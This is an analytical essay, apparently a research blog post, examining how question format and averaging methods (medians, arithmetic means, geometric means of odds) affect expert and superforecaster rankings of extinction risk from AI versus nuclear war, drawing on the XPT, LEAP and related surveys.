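Partition dependence probably didn't pull the XPT's risk estimates towards equal shares, because participants forecast each danger separately and their answers didn't have to add up to a fixed total. It is more likely to have affected the questions about dividing $10,000, 100 researchers and $50 billion, where people had to share a fixed amount among listed topics. If participants leaned towards equal shares, AI's lead in those answers would understate how strongly they favoured it, unless the list gave AI more entries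 than other dangers. AI Impacts' question about five long-run outcomes also required answers that added up to 100%. A pull towards 20% each should have raised the figure for extremely bad outcomes, yet the mean was lower than when researchers answered about extinction alone. So either partition dependence was weak there or something stronger worked against it.

### The LEAP question that was not about probability

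The Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem with a list of three scenarios. One of LEAP's early questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP's panelists would say in December 2030 that each scenario best matched reality.

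The average expert forecast that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. When the institute first published its results, in the report by Murphy and colleagues, it described this figure as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the error in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025). A person who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, and so should a person who is 99% sure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

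The two quantities can differ even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The expert should then expect, on average, 26% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%). The institute's scoring rule penalises the square of the error, so 26% is also the best answer.

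Few people would do that calculation in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted that he had misread the question, and others probably did too, so the answers probably mix probabilities with predicted votes. The institute corrected its text, which now describes the average expert as expecting 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. Its researchers defended the question itself, arguing that they can score a prediction about a vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed. Karger also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which had other support.

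That is fair to the report, but the mistake matters more for the ranking of risks. In LEAP's later forecasts of catastrophe, AI ranks first if progress is rapid, and nuclear war probably ranks first if progress is slow. To know which ranking the experts lean towards, a reader needs the probability they give each scenario and can't get it from the 23%.

Bouchard also objected to the list of scenarios. Even the slow scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, and Bouchard thought the chance of that much progress was well below 1 in 1,000. A respondent who agreed could only choose "slow", so the 28% could include people who expected much less progress than the scenario describes.

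### Whether experts would change their answers as much

The institute had not yet tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts when Karger gave his interview in September 2024. One of its employees, replying in a personal capacity to comments on the announcement, thought their answers would change less than the graduates' had, because most of the experts came in with settled views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The employee admitted that the size of the effect had surprised the team, which had thought a lot about wording but not much about the answer format.

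The commenter who had raised the problem agreed that the effect would be smaller, but pointed out that an effect smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be very large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the employee would be right, but the published figures would still be badly misleading.

Some of the XPT's results support the employee. Superforecasters answering in percentages gave a median of 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030, so they were able to go well below 1%. A settled view is a less convincing defence against anchoring, because an expert who settled on 5% after reading other people's percentages may already have been anchored by them.

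In other studies, experts' answers have depended on how the question was asked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, such as 50%, and others for its probability within a given number of years. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the answers differed on every prediction question. The cancer specialists in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* marked several probabilities on one line from 0 to 1, and seem to have spaced the marks partly for appearance. If a survey used such a line for AI and nuclear war, respondents could separate risks they thought equal, or place close together risks they thought far apart.

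The ranking would change only if asking for odds lowered some estimates more than others. The superforecasters' AI estimate is only five times their nuclear estimate, so nuclear war would overtake AI if asking for odds cut the nuclear estimate a thousandfold and the AI estimate ten-thousandfold.

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities as one of five topics for future research and raised the possibility that forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. The superforecasters' extinction forecasts for 2030 fall in that range, which is another reason to ignore how those forecasts rank the risks. The forecasts for 2100 are well above that range.

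Karger told Rodriguez about a large experiment on low probabilities led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov. It can measure accuracy because it uses questions with known answers, such as how many people lightning kills. Karger hoped to move on to harder questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years' time. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, though he wasn't sure the result would hold up. The institute does not appear to have published the results since.

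A reader who replied to the institute's plans suggested two cheaper methods. Forecasters could first choose an order of magnitude, say between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. The survey could also show people what their answers imply and let them revise those answers. Someone who gave 0.4% for AI and 0.07% for nuclear war would see that they had rated AI almost six times as likely, and could say whether they meant to. This second method would test the ranking directly, which none of the institute's published experiments has done.

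A full test would randomly assign superforecasters, AI experts, nuclear experts and members of the public to answer in percentages or odds, and to see examples of rare events, examples of everyday events or no examples. Everyone would estimate the risk from AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and asteroids, along with a few causes of death that have reliable statistics. Because the scale and the examples would vary independently, researchers could measure the effect of each separately. Comparing the estimates for causes of death with the statistics would show which version of the question produces the most accurate numbers. The researchers would also need to count how many people rank each danger first.

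A few dozen people per version would be enough to detect a drop of several orders of magnitude. But if one format cut the share of people who rank AI first from 60% to 50%, detecting the change reliably would take nearly 400 people per version, and only 88 superforecasters answered the XPT's questions on AI. With groups that small, researchers would do better to give the same people both versions, several weeks apart and in random order.

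## Whether the method of averaging changes the order

Researchers have to combine people's answers into one figure per risk, and this step alone can reverse the order. In this invented example, five people estimate the chance of extinction from AI and from nuclear war.

| Respondent | AI | Nuclear war | AI divided by nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 0.002 |
| Second | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
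| Third | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 5% | 0.2% | 25 |
| Fifth | 20% | 0.5% | 40 |

The next table shows these answers combined in seven ways. For each risk, p₁ to pₙ are the n answers as probabilities and o₁ to oₙ are the same answers as odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25.

| Method | How it works | AI | Nuclear war | Comes first |
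|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 5.0% | 0.19% | AI |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest answers, then take the mean of the rest | 1.7% | 0.13% | AI |
| Median | Sort the answers and take the middle one | 0.05% | 0.1% | Nuclear war |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.09% | 0.14% | Nuclear war |
| Geometric mean of odds | O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then O/(1 + O) | 0.09% | 0.14% | Nuclear war |
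| Share who put it first | Number who rate it above every other risk, divided by n | 40% | 60% | Nuclear war |
| Pairwise majority | One risk beats another if more people rate it higher than rate it lower | 2 votes | 3 votes | Nuclear war |

### What each method rewards

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answers. The fifth respondent's 20% makes up four-fifths of the AI total, and cutting it to 2% would lower AI's mean from 5.0% to 1.4%. Cutting the first respondent's answer from one in a million to one in a trillion would not visibly change the mean.

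The median ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. If the fifth respondent were certain that AI would kill everyone, AI's median would still be 0.05%. A trimmed mean is a compromise that guards against one extreme answer at each end, but two people here gave high answers for AI, so one of those answers remains after trimming. *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, a course text, lists the mean, median, trimmed mean and weighted mean, the last of which counts some people's answers more than others'.

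An answer's effect on a geometric mean depends on how many times larger or smaller it is than the other answers. If the first respondent cut their AI estimate by a factor of 100,000, the geometric mean for AI would fall by a factor of 10.

Geometric means are also useful for ranking because their ratio reflects how each person rates one risk relative to another, so general pessimism cancels out. AI's geometric mean of probabilities is 0.63 times nuclear war's, which is exactly the geometric mean of the five ratios in the last column of the first table. With odds, the match is approximate but very close when the probabilities are small.

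Medians don't have this property. In the earlier example with 88 superforecasters, the median for AI was five times the median for nuclear war, although 86 of the 88 thought nuclear war was twice as likely as AI. Geometric means would have put nuclear war first, at almost twice the figure for AI.

The two methods that use only ranks ignore the size of the estimates. They treat the fourth respondent, who thinks AI 25 times as likely as nuclear war, the same as someone who thinks it slightly more likely. They are therefore the right methods for testing whether most people in a group put AI first, but poor ones for deciding how much to spend on AI risk.

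With more than two risks, the two rank methods can also produce different winners. Suppose 40% of people put AI first, 35% put nuclear war first and 25% put pandemics first, and everyone in the last two groups puts AI last. AI has the largest share of first places, but it loses to both nuclear war and pandemics by 60% to 40% in pairwise comparisons. Pairwise majority may also produce no winner, because a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

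### Why disagreement raises the mean

AI leads on the arithmetic mean in the example because its five answers are much further apart than the answers for nuclear war. The effect has a simple formula when estimates are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the estimates. If the spread is one order of magnitude, so that about two-thirds of the answers lie within a factor of ten of the median, σ is 2.3 and the mean is about 14 times the median. If the spread is half an order of magnitude, σ is 1.15 and the mean is about 1.9 times the median.

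Two risks could both have a median of 0.1% but have means of 0.19% and 1.4%, because people disagree more about the second. If people disagree more about AI than about nuclear war, AI could rank first by mean even if the typical respondent thought it less dangerous.

### The argument over pooling odds

The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians for the XPT. On tournament questions that have since resolved, it found that the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. That supports combining answers, but it doesn't show that the median is better than other averages.

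Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, partly because it has done well in tests of accuracy. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared several methods on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the median and the arithmetic mean. A later comparison on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions gave the same order, with average squared errors of 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. The differences were small, and giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy more than changing the average did. Few of these questions involved probabilities like one in a million, where the choice of average matters most.

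Another argument for the geometric mean of odds concerns new evidence. Suppose two experts put a risk at 10% and 0.1%, and agree that a discovery should triple the odds. The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether they average their views before or after taking the discovery into account. With the arithmetic mean, averaging first gives 13.8%, while tripling the odds first gives 12.6%. It seems wrong for the order to matter when the experts agree about the evidence.

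The geometric mean of probabilities lacks this property, and the chances it gives for an event and its opposite may not add up to 100%. If one forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and another gives 99%, the geometric mean is 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain. The geometric mean of odds avoids this problem and gives a 95.2% chance of rain. For risks far below 1%, the two methods give practically identical results.

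Defenders of pooling odds also object that the arithmetic mean loses information from very low estimates. If one expert says 10% and the other lowers their estimate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. An average should fall like this if the second expert has good evidence that the risk is tiny.

Critics, including Ord, think this is sometimes the wrong response. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability is 5.5%, which is the arithmetic mean, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

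The difference matters when people use the figure to make decisions. Suppose someone must choose between a guaranteed 10 and a gamble that pays 500 if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. If two experts put the chance of success at 10% and 0.1%, the gamble is worth about 25 using the arithmetic mean and about 5 using the geometric mean of odds. If the second expert said 0.0000001% instead, the geometric mean would make the gamble worth almost nothing, even though there might still be an even chance that the first expert was right. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction faces a similar choice.

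Experts often calculate a tiny probability from a model and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. This weakens the reply that a careful forecaster would give such a probability only with very strong evidence, so the estimate deserves its influence. At least one superforecaster in the XPT gave a probability of one in 100 billion for AI, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify a figure that low. A geometric mean gives such an answer a lot of influence because, measured in odds, it is nine orders of magnitude below 1%, while 92% is only about three above.

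No average is right in every case. Suppose someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players see only their own cards, and both say that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Any average of their answers is 50%. But a player holding the king would have said 0%, so the third player must have it, and the correct answer is 100%.

A reasonable rule is to average probabilities when the estimates rest on rival assumptions, only one of which can be true, and to pool odds when each person has already weighed all the arguments. The XPT fits neither case perfectly. Its participants spent months reading each other's arguments, which favours pooling odds, but few changed their minds, and some of their disagreements come from incompatible views of how AI will develop.

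Some forecasters also "extremize" the pooled odds by raising them to a power above 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. Using the same power for AI and nuclear war can't change which ranks higher. For risks below 50%, it makes the higher risk look larger relative to the lower one.

### The tournament's answers, averaged three ways

The XPT's individual answers are public. The next table combines superforecasters' and experts' answers about extinction from 2023 to 2100, using 163 estimates for AI and 161 for nuclear war. It converts each answer into a constant annual risk and omits answers of exactly zero. The geometric means of probabilities and of odds are the same at the precision shown, so they share a row.

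| Risk of extinction per year | AI | Nuclear war | Natural causes other than disease | Any cause | AI divided by nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.013% | 0.0013% | 0.00006% | 0.029% | 10 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.0009% | 0.00005% | 0.014% | 6 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.12% | 0.021% | 0.008% | 0.165% | 6 |

AI comes first whichever average is used, and its lead is largest on the median. So its first place in this group does not depend on a few very high answers.

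The averaging method changes the sizes of the estimates far more than their order. For both AI and nuclear war, the arithmetic mean is 22 times the geometric mean. Comparing nuclear war's arithmetic mean with AI's geometric mean would therefore make the risk from nuclear war look almost four times as large as the risk from AI. The opposite comparison would make the risk from AI look more than a hundred times as large.

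If the AI answers were lognormal, their mean would be nearly 3,000 times their median, because the middle 90% span a factor of about 489,000. The actual mean is about nine times the median. For nuclear war, the middle 90% span a factor of about 5,800, so the lognormal formula predicts a mean 32 times the median. The actual mean is 16 times the median.

The formula fails so badly for AI because a probability can't exceed 100%. The median AI estimate for the whole period is about 1%, so an estimate can be at most about 100 times higher than the median, but it can be almost any number of times lower. Much of the extra disagreement about AI is among the low estimates, which reduces the geometric mean but hardly affects the arithmetic mean. The five-respondent example shows what can happen, but the tournament's answers are distributed differently.

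Converting the answers into yearly risks exaggerates the highest ones, which favors AI when risks are ranked by arithmetic mean. The highest AI answer was about 92% for the whole period. Even with the largest correction compatible with this maximum, AI's arithmetic mean for the period would be at least 3.5% and nuclear war's at most 1.6%, so the order would stay the same.

Dividing the geometric mean for AI risk by the one for nuclear risk gives roughly the geometric mean of participants' own AI-to-nuclear ratios, which the published medians can't provide. By this measure, participants rated AI risk about six times as high as nuclear risk. The match is inexact because anyone who gave zero for one risk is left out of that risk's mean but not the other's. The ratio also doesn't show how many participants put AI first.

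The table also combines experts and superforecasters. If the experts' geometric means over the whole period were about 2% for AI and 0.3% for nuclear war, roughly matching their medians, the superforecasters' geometric means would have to be about 0.1% and 0.02%. The superforecasters' estimate for AI would still be about five times their estimate for nuclear war, the same ratio as between their medians.

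A single answer of zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so the analyst must decide how to treat zeros. Seven people gave zero for AI and ten gave zero for nuclear war, and most of them were superforecasters. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) changed 0 to 0.1% and 100% to 99.9% in forecasts of world events. That is harmless for ordinary questions, but in the XPT it would turn a zero for extinction from nuclear war into roughly the median answer. Replacing each zero with one in a quadrillion would instead raise AI's lead on the geometric mean from six to about nine, because more people gave zero for nuclear war.

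The organisers asked about pathogens separately, so the table has no column for them. The arithmetic mean still indicates roughly where they rank, because means, unlike medians, add up across causes. Subtracting AI, nuclear war and the natural causes from the 0.165% a year for any cause leaves about 0.016% for pathogens and everything else, about an eighth of the AI figure. If participants' answers were consistent with each other, engineered pathogens must rank well below AI on the mean.

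The order is more likely to change where the superforecasters' median for AI came second, as it did for extinction by 2030. In the tournament's first stage, one superforecaster gave AI a 21.9% chance of causing extinction by then. That answer alone would raise the mean of 89 people's forecasts to almost 0.25%, about 2,500 times the group's final median. AI would then rank first by the mean because of one person, unless someone gave a similarly high answer for nuclear war.

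The order for catastrophe by 2100 could change even more easily. The superforecasters' median for nuclear war was about twice their median for AI, so AI would rank above nuclear war by the mean if disagreement made the ratio of mean to median about twice as large for AI. If the answers were lognormal and those for nuclear war had a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude, a spread of 0.7 for AI would be enough.

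### Averaging the steps of one argument

A different averaging problem arises when someone estimates a risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, as Ord did for AI and nuclear war. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay posted under the name Froolow, Bates argued that people who do this overlook how uncertain each step is.

Bates started from a model by Joseph Carlsmith in which an AI catastrophe happens only if all six steps occur. The steps include AI being hard to align with human aims, and a misaligned system gaining enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Bates asked readers of Astral Codex Ten and two related forums for the probability of each step, and 42 people replied. A computer then picked one person's answer for the first step, another's for the second and so on, multiplied these probabilities together, and repeated the process 5,000 times. Sandberg, Drexler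 and Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

About half the simulated results were below 3%, while roughly 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, far below the 18.7% that Bates got by ignoring the uncertainty. Bates explains that one unlikely step makes the whole product low, and no later step can offset it because no probability can exceed 100%. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change that.

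The explanation is correct about the typical simulation, but uncertainty about the steps doesn't by itself lower the arithmetic mean. If the steps are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Bates's figures show that most of the drop comes from the choice of average.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
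| Mixing answers from different people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers cuts the arithmetic mean by almost half, and switching to the geometric mean of odds then divides the estimate by six.

Both moves can be challenged. Mixing assumes that someone's answer on one step is unrelated to their answers on the others. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of the six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.0001% and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives a mean of only 2.6%, because most combinations include several of the first person's low figures. If the two disagree about how dangerous AI is in general, those combinations describe a view that nobody holds. Bates acknowledges that the method is fragile when answers are correlated, but found only modest correlations in the survey.

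The geometric mean is harder to defend here than when combining forecasters' estimates. Suppose you win a bet if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so you should bet as though it were 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. If Bates's simulations represent different ways the world might be, someone placing a bet should use the arithmetic mean, 9.6%.

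The structure of a model also affects its estimate. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe happens only if every step goes wrong, so each extra step can only lower the total probability. A model in which any one of several failures is enough tends to raise estimates. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) makes a related criticism of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of AI risk. It argues that, for someone with no reason to favour one answer over another, the relationship between the model's layers makes the probability of doom higher than it first appears.

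Bates applied the method only to AI, so the result can't show whether AI comes first. Estimates of nuclear extinction also multiply the probabilities of uncertain steps, such as a full-scale war, a severe nuclear winter and every group of survivors dying out, so the same method would probably lower them too. Even if the nuclear estimate isn't lowered, Bates's 1.6% for AI is more than twice the 0.7% that the XPT's general-risk experts gave for extinction from nuclear war, though the 1.6% also includes outcomes in which people are disempowered but survive.

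## Why AI estimates are spread so widely

An average doesn't show how widely estimates vary. In the XPT, superforecasters' highest estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest estimate above zero. If people disagree more about AI than about other dangers, that could be a reason to doubt that AI ranks first or to take the risk from AI more seriously.

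### Measuring disagreement

On an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%, one in a thousand and one in a billion are practically the same point, even though they differ by a factor of a million. The gap between 20% and 30% is easy to see, but it is only a factor of 1.5. A logarithmic scale shows both differences in proportion because it gives every factor of ten the same width. It also suits rankings, which depend on how many times larger one risk is than another. However, it cannot show zero, which a few participants gave as their estimate.

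The gap between the highest and lowest answers depends on only two people. The range for nuclear war is also enormous, because one superforecaster put the risk of extinction from it at one in a trillion. A more robust measure leaves out the top and bottom 5% of answers. The remaining answers for AI, from superforecasters and experts combined, run from about 0.00009% to 37%, a factor of roughly 390,000, or 5.6 orders of magnitude. (The factor of 489,000 in the previous section was for yearly risks, which make the highest answers proportionally larger.) For nuclear war, the factor is about 5,800, or 3.8 orders of magnitude.

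| Who answered | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Extinction from nuclear war by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Highest answer about 100 billion times the lowest above zero | Centred near 1 in 1,000, with one answer of 1 in a trillion |
| AI experts | All but two between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty | Further apart than the superforecasters |
| Nuclear experts | Slightly closer together than on nuclear war | A few orders of magnitude |
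| General-risk experts | One or two orders of magnitude | Similar to the nuclear experts |
| Superforecasters and experts together, middle 90% | Factor of about 390,000 | Factor of about 5,800 |

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reported that the tournament's largest disagreement was about AI. That is true of the combined answers, but combining them exaggerates how much more people disagreed about AI than about nuclear war, because experts as a whole were further from superforecasters on AI. Within most groups, people disagreed only somewhat more about AI. The AI experts were about as far apart on AI as the superforecasters were, and further apart on nuclear war.

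The nuclear experts appear to be an exception, having disagreed more about nuclear extinction than about AI, but this may be an error in the data extraction. The extraction gives their median for nuclear extinction as 3%, whereas the official figure is 0.55%. Nuclear and biology experts together gave AI 2%, so the 3% could be the nuclear experts' estimate for AI, with the two columns swapped. If so, they too disagreed more about AI.

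Superforecasters also agreed more closely on natural causes than on AI, though a few participants gave very high answers. The mean of all participants' answers is well over 100 times the median for natural causes other than disease, and nine times the median for AI.

Most of the disagreement about AI is at the low end. The 95th percentile is about 37 times the combined median, while the 5th is about 10,000 times lower. In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad put the risk from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%. Some readers reacted with disbelief, but that estimate wouldn't have placed him among the most sceptical tenth of the superforecasters.

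### No record and many steps

One explanation is that AI forecasters have neither observations of similar events nor physical models to base their estimates on. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts this with asteroid risk. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones happen, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

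Even plentiful data may be of little use for estimating the risk of extinction. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, takes the trend from a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and extends it to an attack that kills everyone, which gives a chance of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. But the death tolls in the data span about three orders of magnitude, and the extension adds another seven. If the trend curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower.

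If records of past events made people's estimates more similar, natural disasters and nuclear war should produce less disagreement than AI, and among the superforecasters they did. But the answers for nuclear war still span nearly four orders of magnitude. A lack of data is therefore a better explanation for why all extinction estimates vary widely than for why AI estimates vary more.

Long chains of reasoning could explain some of the spread. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he assumed Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. If he had kept 50% for the first stage but assumed that surviving it would raise the chance at each later stage to 90%, his estimate would have been about 30%. Neither set of assumptions is obviously unreasonable, but the resulting estimates differ by a factor of about 15.

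If people's disagreements about different steps are unrelated, the total spread grows with the square root of the number of steps. Carlsmith's model of AI risk has six steps. If people typically differed from the middle answer by a factor of about five at each step, six steps would produce the XPT's spread on AI, and three would produce roughly its spread on nuclear war. But it isn't clear that people use twice as many steps for AI, and Ord used two for each danger.

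### Timing and definitions

People also disagree about when anyone will build a dangerous AI system. This probably explains much of the spread in estimates for early dates, since someone who expects no such system by 2030 will put the chance of extinction by then near zero. The AI experts' answers for 2030 ran from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, a much wider spread than for 2100.

Timing matters less for the later date. When the institute told participants to assume AGI by 2070, the AI experts' median fell from nine times the superforecasters' to six times. Most of the gap remained, although the follow-up question's wording makes the comparison rough. In LEAP, assuming rapid rather than slow AI progress multiplied the experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 by five, which is large for policy but very small compared with a factor of 390,000.

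The people most and least concerned about AI expect fairly similar things in the next few years. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT points to surprisingly close agreement between the two groups on 45 shorter-run indicators. They seem to disagree mainly about what a very capable system would do and whether people could stop it.

Differences in how the outcome is defined explain more of the disagreement between surveys than within the XPT, where everyone had the same definition of extinction. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover has about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction. Shlegeris could therefore answer 35% if asked about takeover, or about 9% if asked about extinction caused by one. In the institute's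 follow-up project with worried and sceptical participants, the ratio between the two groups' medians was about 170 for existential catastrophe and 32 for a less extreme outcome.

Forecasters may also make different assumptions about precautions. One reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* notes that astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to deflect it. No such baseline exists for AI, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. But this ambiguity may not matter much, since Ord's estimate of total existential risk only doubled when he imagined a world that mostly ignored such risks.

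### Familiarity with the arguments

Sceptics may be unfamiliar with the arguments. Severin Field tested this in a survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Of the 111 people in his sample, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

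Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. They then read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth, a news article about AI, didn't mention extinction.

The answers formed two clusters. People in the first tended to think that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, that anyone could switch off a misbehaving system, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. People in the second expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

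Many respondents did not know the AI safety literature. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The better respondents knew it, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The difference was clearer for "scalable oversight", ways of supervising systems more capable than people. Of those who knew the term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who did not.

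These patterns don't show that learning the concepts makes people worry. The safety researchers know the concepts from their work and were far more worried than everyone else. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was about two standard deviations above the others', that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.23, even if familiarity made no difference to how worried the other 91% were.

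Randomly assigning texts is a better test of cause and effect, and Field found that none of the texts had a significant effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so he could have missed a modest effect. But the XPT's participants had four months to explain their reasoning to each other, and Karger and colleagues found that neither side persuaded the other much. The Harvard audience's first estimates also depended little on how much people had read. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain why some people are unconcerned, but it can't explain most of the disagreement among people who have heard them.

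Field's survey also measured people's agreement with statements, not their probability estimates. It covered only AI, so it can't show whether the same people would have disagreed less about nuclear war.

### Temperament and habits of answering

General pessimism explains part of the spread, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for other dangers. Optimism can also extend to every danger. One XPT participant remembered a teammate who believed humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. Someone with that belief would give every danger almost no chance of causing extinction.

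If pessimism multiplies all of a person's estimates by the same factor, it can't explain why AI estimates are spread more widely than nuclear war estimates. If both sets of estimates also follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, pessimism could explain at most about 45% of the variance in the AI estimates. The rest would have to come from something that affects the AI estimates differently.

People also put different numbers on events they consider unlikely. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because being 99% sure that it won't erupt would seem arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Another person who knows just as little might write one in a million, and both may mean only "very unlikely".

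Habits like these can have a huge effect. When the institute changed the answer format and added examples of rare events, the graduates' median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, more than the range of the middle 90% of answers from experts and superforecasters. Some XPT participants also seem to have been careless. One participant recalled teammates who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and someone who answered that fewer than 100 more people would ever live.

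But answering habits should affect nuclear estimates too, perhaps more, because those estimates are smaller. These habits can explain why the sceptics' figures for AI are so far apart, but not why people disagree more about AI than about nuclear war.

Copying other people's estimates can reduce disagreement. One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others treated Ord's 10% as the highest estimate they could respectably give. The general-risk experts were the most united on AI, and many of them probably knew the same earlier estimates. Their agreement could come from good evidence or from reading each other's work.

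The most likely reason people disagree more about AI than about other risks is that they have different views of how a very capable system would behave, and no existing record or test can settle who is right. Long chains of reasoning and different ways of writing small numbers then widen these differences to several orders of magnitude.

### Why the spread might undermine AI's lead

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that the estimates mostly reflect how much different groups worry about AI. titotal also considers existential risk estimates too uncertain to be informative. If they are right, AI's first place in the rankings is only weak evidence that it is the greatest danger.

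Whichever danger ranks first deserves extra suspicion, because when dangers are ranked using unreliable estimates, the overestimated ones tend to move up the list. The danger with the least reliable estimate has the best chance of reaching the top by mistake. In a simulation of 100 invented threats, with errors typically of up to a factor of 100, the top-ranked threat usually looked about 60,000 times as likely as it really was. With ten threats, it looked about 1,000 times as likely. These factors depend on the simulation's assumptions, especially that nearly all the threats were extremely unlikely. The top-ranked threat could even look less likely than it really was if there were few threats, the errors were small, the true risks differed widely and the estimates were strongly biased downwards.

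The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the risk that a typical danger poses, and to move unreliable estimates further. If true risks vary between dangers with a standard deviation of τ, and estimates have errors with a standard deviation of σ, both in orders of magnitude, an estimate should keep this share of its distance from the typical risk:

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the errors are as large as the XPT's spreads, and true risks vary as much as the AI errors do, the AI estimate keeps 50% of its distance from the typical risk and the nuclear estimate keeps 69%. The table applies these percentages to the superforecasters' medians, using two invented values for the typical risk.

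| | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' medians | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Adjusted towards a typical risk of 0.001% | 0.019% | 0.019% |
| Adjusted towards a typical risk of 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.08% |

AI's fivefold lead shrinks with the higher starting point and disappears with the lower one. Ord has a similar disagreement with people who start from a tiny probability for any unprecedented disaster.

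The calculation also treats the median of 88 people's estimates as no more reliable than one person's guess. If their errors were unrelated, the median would be much more accurate and would need little adjustment. But asking more people wouldn't correct a mistake about AI that they all made. The case for treating AI's rank as uncertain therefore depends on people sharing errors as well as on the spread of their estimates.

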